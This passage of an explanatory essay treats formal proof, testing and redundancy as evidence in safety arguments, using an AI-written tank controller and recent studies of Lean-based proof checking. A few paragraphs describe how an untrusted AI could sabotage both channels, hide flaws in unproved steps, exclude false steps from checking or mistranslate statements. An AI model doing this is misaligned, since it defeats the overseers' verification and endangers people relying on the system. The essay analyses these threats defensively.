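At the start of this example, the assessor puts the chance that the specification is wrong at only about 0.03%, and the same for the oracle, but believes that if one is wrong, the other almost certainly is too. When the tests find no failures, a good program becomes more likely, but so, slightly, does a faulty oracle, since either would explain the result. Because the assessor expects the two faults to occur together, the chance that the specification is wrong also rises, from 0.034% to 0.042%.

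Then the verification succeeds. The assessor had thought the program less than 1% likely to be perfect, and verification against a correct specification almost never passes an imperfect program. Success is therefore unlikely if the specification is correct but certain if it is wrong, so doubt about the specification rises to 3.7%. In nearly all the cases where the specification is wrong, the oracle is wrong too, so the tests provide no evidence and the program probably fails too often. Doubt about the claim therefore rises from 0.04% to 3.3%.

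In Littlewood and Wright's figures, the verification result multiplies doubt about the specification by almost 90, while the tests raise it by only about a quarter. Littlewood and Wright nevertheless emphasise the effect of the tests.

They doubt that real experts would hold all the beliefs in this example, such as near certainty about the specification. They also found no case in which adding successful tests to a successful verification lowered confidence, and proved that this cannot happen when the claim is that the system never fails. Even so, if everyone expects the tank's program to have faults and the proof succeeds at the first attempt, the engineers should check whether the specification requires too little.

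### Possible perfection

A proof can also support a separate backup component. Suppose the engineers leave the AI-written controller as it is and add a simple cut-off that opens a relief valve when the pressure gets too high. The tank is safe on a given demand if either the controller or the cut-off works. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) analyse this arrangement, which they call a two-channel system, in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*.

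Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it is free of faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler. Assessors might believe that a system like the backup has a perfect design, one that will never cause a critical failure.

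Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and a perfect channel never does. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect simple channel, that it fails whenever the complex one does. Then

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 0.01, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. This figure covers only design faults, so engineers have to add the risk of hardware faults such as a sticking valve.

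Multiplying two failure rates would not be valid in the same way, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of these but never on the rest. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000. Even if their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of demands, which is one in 10,000. Multiplying the two failure rates gives one in a million, which is too low because when one channel fails, the demand is hard, so the other is more likely to fail too.

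Imperfection is different because it is a property of the whole channel, not of its response to one demand. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, explain this with two urns. One contains every demand that might occur, and the other every program that the same kind of team might have written for the simple channel. Drawing a program determines whether the simple channel is perfect, and drawing a demand determines whether the complex channel fails. If p_A and p_B are known, the result of one draw gives no information about the result of the other.

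The property has to be perfection rather than having a valid proof, because a proof can be valid even when the specification is wrong. The proof is evidence that p_B, the probability that the software is not perfect, is small. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for well-verified software.

### When the two probabilities are uncertain

Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly. An assessor who sees the complex channel fail in testing may suspect that its developers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust the simple channel less too. The assessor can then no longer simply multiply the best estimates of the two probabilities.

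Suppose there is a 1% chance that both teams misread the requirements. If they did, the complex channel fails on a tenth of demands (p_A = 0.1) and the simple one is certainly imperfect (p_B = 1). If they didn't, neither channel ever fails, so both values are 0. The average of p_A is 0.001 and that of p_B is 0.01, so multiplying them gives 0.00001. But the average of p_A × p_B is 1% × 0.1 × 1, or 0.001, which is 100 times as large. This equals the average of p_A alone, so the backup does not lower the bound.

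Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for mistakes common to both channels, and assuming that the system always fails if there is one. The probability of failure is then at most about

C + p_A × p_B.

With C at 0.00001 and the earlier values for the channels, the total is 0.00002. Improving both channels until each probability is 0.0001 would reduce the product to one in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 0.00001, because C does not change. If one untrusted AI wrote both channels, C must also include the chance that it sabotaged both, and a value as low as 0.00001 would be hard to defend.

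*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives another answer, which is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. This requires no judgement about how the assessor's beliefs are related. If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 0.00001 and 95% confident that p_B is below 0.01, they can be at least 90% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in ten million.

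That claim gives no information about the remaining 10% doubt. If the assessor needs a single probability of failure, the same beliefs limit it only to about 5%, because they allow a 5% chance that the complex channel always fails and the simple one is imperfect. The limit falls to about one in 100,000 if the assessor can also rule out extreme values, so that p_A is certainly below 0.001 and p_B certainly below 0.1.

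Littlewood and Povyakalo also give a rule for assessors who use pessimistic figures to allow for dependence. If they raise each average by one standard deviation, a measure of how uncertain they are about it, the product of the raised averages is a safe upper limit for the average probability of system failure.

Some backups are too complex to be perfect. For two ordinary channels, *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) uses the assessor's confidence that the channels fail together no more often than they would if their failures were independent. If each channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and this confidence is 90%, the system's probability of failure on a demand is at most about one in 10,000. After 2,000 demands without a system failure, that limit falls to about one in 48,000.

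### Evidence for perfection

Testing is a poor way to establish that a channel is perfect, because a channel with a tiny failure rate is almost as likely to produce a long run without failures. Zhao and colleagues report that, if an assessor states only a few prior beliefs, even endless successful tests may not raise the guaranteed level of confidence in perfection.

They therefore replace perfection with quasi-perfection, which means a failure probability no greater than some small number ε. For a reactor that expects 100 demands in its lifetime, ε could be one in 10,000, since the chance of getting through all 100 without a failure would still be about 99%. If p_B is now the probability that the simple channel is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

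P(system fails on a demand) ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B.

The extra term can raise the bound considerably. With p_A at 0.001, p_B at 0.01 and the reactor's value of ε, the bound is about one in 9,000, compared with one in 100,000 for the same p_B under perfection. A smaller ε lowers the bound but needs more testing to support it. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, where ε is one in a million, 100,000 successful tests reduce the upper limit on p_B only from 78% to 74%, while ten million reduce it to 0.014%. Few engineers could run ten million realistic tests, so most of the confidence has to come from simplicity and proof.

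Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, points out an odd consequence of assuming that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. If the complex channel fails during a test and the simple one works, the assumption implies that the simple channel is perfect, so a failure of one channel seems to prove that the system can never fail. Popov confirms that the assumption remains cautious when testing shows no failures, but not necessarily when it shows some. Assessors can use it to obtain a bound, but they should not treat it as a fact when they learn from later failures.

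### Shared mistakes

As the misread drawing showed, a shared cause does less harm than expected when an argument needs all its parts. It does more when the parts are meant to back each other up. If the separate doubts stay the same, every extra point of overlap makes it one point less likely that something is wrong and one point more likely that everything is. With a 10% doubt about each of two parts, confidence in the claim is:

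| | Mistakes never coincide | Mistakes are independent | Mistakes always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim needs both parts | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| Either part is enough | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Assuming independence therefore slightly overstates doubt when the argument needs every part and the parts share their mistakes, but it can greatly understate doubt when the parts are backups for each other. In the second row, doubt rises from 1% if the mistakes are independent to 10% if they coincide completely.

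Littlewood and Rushby describe a 2005 case in which an Airbus A340 lost power in two engines over Europe although it had plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever one was rated healthier. The one in use calculated the right commands but could not send them. A separate monitor detected the low fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. The same faulty definition of a healthy computer had disabled both the pumps and the warning.

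Using different people does not guarantee that their mistakes will be independent. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of physicists' measurements of constants such as the speed of light. It found that physicists had been overconfident about the accuracy of their measurements for more than a century, despite independent teams and peer review.

A proof and a set of tests for the tank are likely to share mistakes if both rely on the formal specification. The engineers can reduce this risk by taking the pass mark for the tests directly from the hazard analysis and measuring the pressure with a separate gauge that records continuously. If the specification covers only the moments when the sensor takes a reading, the proof will miss a dangerous peak between readings, but the gauge may still record it.

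## Which steps are worth proving?

Engineers can spend the same money on a proof, on measurements or on another review. To choose between them, they need to know how much each would add to confidence in the whole argument.

### Birnbaum importance

Reliability engineers face a similar choice when they decide which part of a machine to improve. One standard measure, which *A measure of the importance of roads based on topography and traffic* (2021) traces to Birnbaum (1969), is the change in the reliability of the whole system per unit change in the reliability of one part. If h is the system's reliability and pᵢ is that of part i, the Birnbaum importance of the part is

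∂h/∂pᵢ = h(part i certain to work) − h(part i certain to fail).

*On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) describes this as the probability that the part is critical, when failures are independent. A part is critical when the system works if and only if that part works. In an argument, a part "works" if it is true.

When an argument needs all its parts and they are independent, the importance of one part is the product of the confidences in the others. In version two of the tank argument, this is 0.92 for the tank model, 0.89 for the specification, 0.86 for the hardware and for the side claim, and 0.85 for the proof. Removing one point of doubt about the tank model therefore raises confidence in the argument by 0.92 points. The least certain part is always the most important by this measure, but the differences here are small, and they disappear if we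 use the sum of doubts instead. The amount of doubt that can be removed matters more, and it is 8 points for the tank model and 0.1 for the proof.

The order reverses for alternatives. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) notes that the most reliable of several parallel components has the highest Birnbaum importance. Suppose two independent lines of support have confidences of 95% and 90%, and either is enough on its own. The importance of each is the probability that the other is wrong, so it is 0.10 for the stronger line and 0.05 for the weaker.

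Although the stronger line has the higher Birnbaum importance, proving the weaker one would reduce the combined doubt more. Birnbaum importance is the rate at which the combined doubt falls as doubt about one line falls, but a proof removes nearly all the doubt about a line at once. If a proof leaves 0.1% doubt, proving the stronger line leaves a combined doubt of 0.1% × 10%, or 0.01%, while proving the weaker one leaves 0.1% × 5%, or 0.005%. A better ranking multiplies each line's importance by the amount of doubt the work would remove.

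Engineers can also use the measure before anyone has assigned confidences, by setting them all to one half. If a claim needs A and also needs either B or C, then A has an importance of 3/4, and B and C each have an importance of 1/4. If a claim needs all its parts, this version gives every part the same score, so it doesn't help engineers choose between them.

Shared causes change the ranking. *A variance-based importance index for systems with dependent components* (2024) notes that one of Birnbaum's original definitions covers only independent components, and that others have since extended it. Suppose the specification has 5 points of doubt and shares 3 of them with the tank model because of the misread drawing. Removing all doubt about the specification alone then gains as little as 2 points, because the misreading would still spoil the model. Checking the drawing would gain 3 points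 by itself.

### The net gain from a proof

A proof removes one doubt and introduces others. For a claim that needs all its parts, the gain under the sum of doubts is

net gain = old doubt − (doubt left in the proof + doubt about the translation).

The translation is the step from what people mean to the formal statement. For the tank's code, the net gain is 10 − (0.1 + 5), or 4.9 points. Better tests of the real tank might gain about as much, since cutting doubt about the tank model from 8% to 3% would gain 5 points. Under the product rule, version one with these tests and version two without them both have a confidence of 84.7%.

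Replacing a judgement with a proof can lower overall confidence. The doubt about the hardware is only 1%, so replacing that judgement with a proof whose specification carries a 5% doubt would lower confidence by more than 4 percentage points.

Proofs that share a specification should be evaluated together. Suppose the code has four modules, each with a 4% doubt, and a single specification with a 5% doubt would cover them all. Proving one module gives 4 − (0.1 + 5), a net loss of 1.1 points. Proving all four gives 16 − (0.4 + 5), a net gain of 10.6 points. Engineers who considered the modules one at a time would reject every proof.

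Effort matters too. If the proof of the tank's code took six months and the tests took two, the proof would gain 0.8 points a month and the tests 2.5, so the tests should come first. Barrett and colleagues propose a similar ranking for doubts about a safety case, based on how much a doubt could lower confidence in the top claim, whether it threatens the logic of the argument, how likely it is to turn out to be justified and how much work it would take to resolve.

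A program can do some of this ranking. *From Sorry to QED* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MathEye, which selects what to leave to human judgement. An AI drafts a proof in Lean, and MathEye replaces each failing fragment with a placeholder. It then maps which claims depend on which, and searches for the set of claims that a person could confirm with the least effort to complete the proof. In one example, a person could confirm either two small facts, with a total effort score of 3, or a single lemma that follows from them, with a score of 2, so MathEye selects the lemma.

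MathEye showed mathematics students 187 yes-or-no questions about 30 theorems from graduate examinations, compared with 416 when its questions covered every gap. It completed 28 of the proofs. People spent a median of 184 seconds on each theorem.

These proofs still depend on the students' answers. With about six questions per theorem and a 1% doubt about each answer, the doubts add up to about 6%. MathEye chooses questions using a formula that averages their difficulty and adds a penalty for their number. That suits a system designed to save time, but for a safety argument the formula should add up the doubts about the answers, since one wrong answer can invalidate the result.

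### Why the share of proved steps misleads

Proving 90% of an argument's steps can add little confidence if the doubt is concentrated in the other 10%. Suppose an argument needs 100 independent steps, of which 90 are easy, with a 0.1% doubt about each, and ten are hard, with a 5% doubt about each. Confidence in the argument is 0.999⁹⁰ × 0.95¹⁰, or about 55%. Perfect proofs of all 90 easy steps would raise it only to 60%, slightly less than perfect proofs of just two hard steps would.

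People often prove the easy steps first, because a step that is easy to judge is often also easy to state formally. A high share of proved steps may therefore show only that the engineers started with the work that mattered least.

In other arguments, many small doubts together outweigh a few larger ones. If 1,000 steps each have a 0.1% chance of being wrong and two others each have a 2% chance, confidence in the whole argument is about 35%. Proving the 1,000 easy steps raises it to 96%.

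| Argument | What the engineers prove | Share proved | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 steps at 0.1%, 10 at 5% | The 90 easy steps | 90% | 54.7% | 59.9% |
| 90 steps at 0.1%, 10 at 5% | Two hard steps | 2% | 54.7% | 60.6% |
| 1,000 steps at 0.1%, 2 at 2% | The 1,000 easy steps | 99.8% | 35.3% | 96.0% |

Machine checking suits the last kind of argument best, because people lose concentration over a thousand routine steps, while a proof checker applies the same rules to each. Long calculations and large programs often involve arguments of this kind. The gain is smaller if every step needs its own translation, because a 0.1% doubt about each translation would restore all the doubt the proofs removed.

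### Accidental and deliberate flaws

So far, the doubts have described flaws that fall where they happen to fall. An untrusted AI can choose where to put one.

Suppose engineers have proved 95 of 100 steps, and reviewers catch 70% of the flaws in the other five. If a flaw is equally likely to be in any step, the chance of catching it is

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 98.5%.

An adversary who knows which steps have proofs will put the flaw in one of the five that don't, where the chance of catching it is only 70%. The chance of missing it is then 30%, twenty times the 1.5% for a flaw placed at random. Proving four more steps would raise the chance of catching a random flaw to 99.7%, but the adversary could still use the one unproved step left, where the chance would remain 70%.

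Even 70% may be too high, because it is an average over the five steps. If reviewers catch 80% of flaws in four steps and 30% in the fifth, the average is still 70%, but an adversary who knows the reviewers' habits will put the flaw in the fifth. The engineers therefore need to know where the argument is still weakest if they are worried about deliberate flaws, and how much doubt their proofs have removed in total if they are worried about accidental ones.

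Proof can still help against an adversary by freeing people's time. Reviewing 100 steps once takes as much effort as reviewing five steps twenty times. If reviewers missed flaws independently, four of them would catch over 99% of the flaws in those five steps between them. The limit on repeated review applies here too, so some of the saved time should go to other kinds of checks.

It also matters who wrote each step. If an AI wrote the tank's code and people wrote the specification, a proof of the code covers the part the AI could have sabotaged, and the AI did not write the parts left unproved. The 4.9-point gain does not show this advantage, although the 10% doubt about the code should already include the chance of sabotage. The AI could still look for an innocent omission in the specification and write code that exploits it.

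### Experiments with partly formalised reasoning

Several research groups have checked AI reasoning partly in Lean and partly by informal judgement. In *Safe*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) split solutions to school and college mathematics problems into steps, had an AI translate the steps into Lean, and tried to prove each translation. Of 43,652 steps, they obtained valid Lean statements for 30,809 (70.6%) and proved 25,017 (57.3%). They then combined the pattern of successes and failures with an informal AI judge's score to choose the best of five solutions.

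In *HERMES*, by Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2025), an AI calls Lean while working on a problem, but only for steps it classifies as critical. The system tries to prove both the step and its negation, then returns the result before the AI continues.

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the mixed arguments discussed here. To find the first error in a finished proof, the system breaks the proof into small inferences, picks out the suspicious ones, and checks these with formal proof or exact arithmetic where it can. An AI judges the rest. Across 350 olympiad problems, the system picked out 1,720 of 5,458 inferences, so it formalised at most 31.5%.

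| Study | Task | Steps formalised | Best informal result | With formal checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Choose the best of five solutions (Llama 3.1) | About 70% | 58.1% | 60.0% |
| Ospanov and colleagues | Solve 30 competition problems (DeepSeek-V3.2) | About ten calls to Lean per problem | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Find the first error in 350 proofs (GPT-5.4) | At most 31.5% | 72.3% | 81.4% |

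The study that formalised the largest share of steps had the smallest gain. The tasks and models differ too much for a strict comparison, but this fits the argument that which steps are proved matters more than how many. Part of the gain in Liu and colleagues' experiment came simply from using two scorers. Combining two informal scorers reached 59.6%, 0.4 points below the version with proofs, although the difference was 2.3 points with another model.

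The gain in *HERMES* is three more problems out of 30. The AI itself decided which steps were critical, which works if it is trying to be right, but a deceptive AI could leave the false step out of the ones it chooses to have checked.

Splitting a proof into small pieces may also help even if none of them is formally proved. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had an AI rewrite proofs as self-contained modules in ordinary language and check each module separately. On competition problems, this found roughly 90% of errors, about as many as judging the whole proof, with fewer false alarms. On research papers, it also found more errors.

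Wang and colleagues tested how much each component contributed. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was 53.7% accurate when it judged whole proofs, 71.1% when it reviewed small inferences informally, and 74.0% with the formal and arithmetic checks, so most of the gain came from splitting the proofs into small inferences. For the stronger GPT-5.4, the figures were 72.3%, 73.4% and 81.4%, so most of the gain came from the checks.

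### The errors that remained

The formal checks mainly reduced false alarms. With GPT-5.4, Wang and colleagues' system wrongly rejected 14 of 153 correct proofs, compared with 33 for the informal judge. But it accepted 8 of 197 faulty proofs, the same number as the informal judge. On a second set, from university textbooks, it accepted six of 70 faulty proofs and the informal judge accepted four. For the tank, accepting a bad argument is far worse than rejecting a good one, so safety improved less than the gain in accuracy suggests.

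One likely reason is that a proof can clear a correct step that looks suspicious, but a faulty step that nobody suspects is never sent to the prover. In a sample of 25 faulty proofs, the search for suspicious steps covered the first error in 23.

Translation also caused errors. Two experts reviewed 135 of the system's Lean statements and judged 20 unfaithful to the original step. An automatic filter had accepted 13 of those 20. Some were trivial, and others added assumptions or weakened the conclusion. When Wang and colleagues loosened the filter, accuracy with GPT-5.4 fell to 70.9%, lower than without any formal checks. In *HERMES*, experts judged 80% to 86% of the translations faithful.

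If errors are accidental, a proof still has some value when translation is imperfect. Suppose 10% of steps are wrong and 11% of translations are unfaithful, whether or not the step is wrong. Suppose the system can also prove every unfaithful translation and every faithful translation of a correct step. A wrong step then gets a proof only if its translation is unfaithful, which happens for 1.1% of all steps. About 1.2% of the steps with proofs are wrong, compared with 10% of all steps. The net-gain formula is more cautious because it counts every bad translation as a failure. That caution is appropriate when an untrusted AI does the translating, since it could mistranslate exactly the steps that are wrong.

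Failing to prove a step formally is weak evidence that the step is wrong. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used Lean to label the steps of AI-written proofs and had another AI, Claude Opus 5, audit a sample. The auditor considered 103 of 120 steps sound where the failure seemed to come from the formalisation, and 26 of 60 even where it seemed to come from the mathematics. *LeanSide* (2026) reports the same kind of mistake in a system that checks people's proofs in Lean. The system marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error and another four as incomplete.

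Purely informal checking also has a weakness, because judges tend to make mistakes on the same proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave four leading AI models 200 proofs and counted a proof as right only if the model labelled every step correctly. The models scored between 72% and 80%. If their mistakes were independent, all four would be expected to fail on fewer than one of the 200 proofs, but they all failed on 26. Some of these failures may be due to mistakes in the labels, given the audit results. Even so, a panel of such models would be much less reliable than multiplying their error rates suggests.

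None of these results measures resistance to sabotage. For example, GPT-4o was trying to write correct proofs when it made the errors in Wang and colleagues' study.

### What proofs cost

How much work a proof takes depends heavily on how much of the relevant theory has already been formalised. According to Barkallah and colleagues, formalising research mathematics can take experts months or years, even with substantial help from AI. Ospanov and colleagues note that Lean's mathematical library has more than 56,000 entries for algebra but only about 5,800 for geometry. Geometry made up about 30% of the steps that their system could neither prove nor disprove, but only about 7% of the steps it formalised correctly. For the tank, a proof about arithmetic in the code may take little work, while a proof about heat flow in steel may first require someone to formalise the theory.

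Proving short steps mostly takes computing time. Liu and colleagues' system made about seven attempts at a proof per step on average and needed four to eight times as many model queries as an informal judge. Lowering the maximum from 16 attempts to 8 reduced the average to 2.7, and the system still proved over 80% of the statements. Checking fewer steps reduces computation further. *HERMES* used between a sixth and a quarter as many reasoning tokens (the units of text a model processes) as methods that generate five solutions and choose one.

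Formal proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce, as the 11-day formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. People still have to decide whether a formal statement means what it should, and that work is not getting easier as quickly. Engineers should therefore increasingly compare proofs by the confidence gained per hour of human checking. This favours proofs with short specifications, and large groups of steps that share one.

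### When more confidence changes a decision

A successful proof is useful if it changes what people decide to do. It does not by itself make the tank safer, because the steel and the code stay the same unless the work uncovers a flaw that the engineers then correct.

Barrett and colleagues write the belief that a deployed system will be safe as a function of two things, the probability of safety stated in the claim and confidence in the argument. They leave the function open. The formula that Ord and colleagues applied to catastrophic risks supplies one, but it also needs the risk if the argument is wrong:

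risk = c × r + (1 − c) × w,

where c is confidence in the argument, r is the risk if the argument is right and w is the risk if it is wrong.

Suppose a weld may corrode, so the tank has a 0.01% chance of rupturing in a year even if the pressure stays below the limit. The operator will accept a total risk of 0.2% a year. The table uses the confidence guaranteed by summing the doubts, which is 79% for version one and 83.9% for version two.

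| Yearly risk if the argument is wrong | Total risk, version one | Total risk, version two | Confidence needed to meet the 0.2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.02% | None |
| 1% | 0.22% | 0.17% | 80.8% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 8.1% | 99.6% |

The proof changes the decision only in the middle row. In the top row, the tank would be acceptable with no argument, perhaps because a strong mechanical valve limits the damage. In the bottom row, which might describe code from an AI that may be hostile, the proof removes the most risk, but the total is still about forty times too high.

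For a limit T between r and w, the confidence needed is

c ≥ (w − T) / (w − r).

If w is below T, no confidence in the argument is needed, and if r is above T, no amount is enough. When w is very large, it may be easier to reduce w than to raise c. In the bottom row, the 4.9 points of confidence from the proof reduce the risk only from 10.5% to 8.1%. An independent relief valve that cut the risk from a wrong argument from 50% to 1% would reduce version two's risk to 0.17%.

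Engineers can also use the formula to decide how strong a claim to make. Barrett and colleagues compare a strong claim held with less confidence to a weaker claim held with more. Suppose one argument would rule out any rupture, with 80% confidence, and another would limit the yearly risk to 0.05%, with 95% confidence. If the yearly risk is 1% when the chosen argument is wrong, the overall risk is 0.2% for the strong claim and about 0.1% for the weaker one, so the weaker claim gives better assurance.

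In established industries, standards set part of this balance in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the graded levels for aircraft software, industrial control systems and cars, which require more rigour where failure would do more harm. In their own method, they would accept weaker evidence for a less dangerous item but still require a logically sound argument. Barrett and colleagues note that no comparable standard exists for the most advanced AI systems, so developers must decide for themselves how much confidence is enough.
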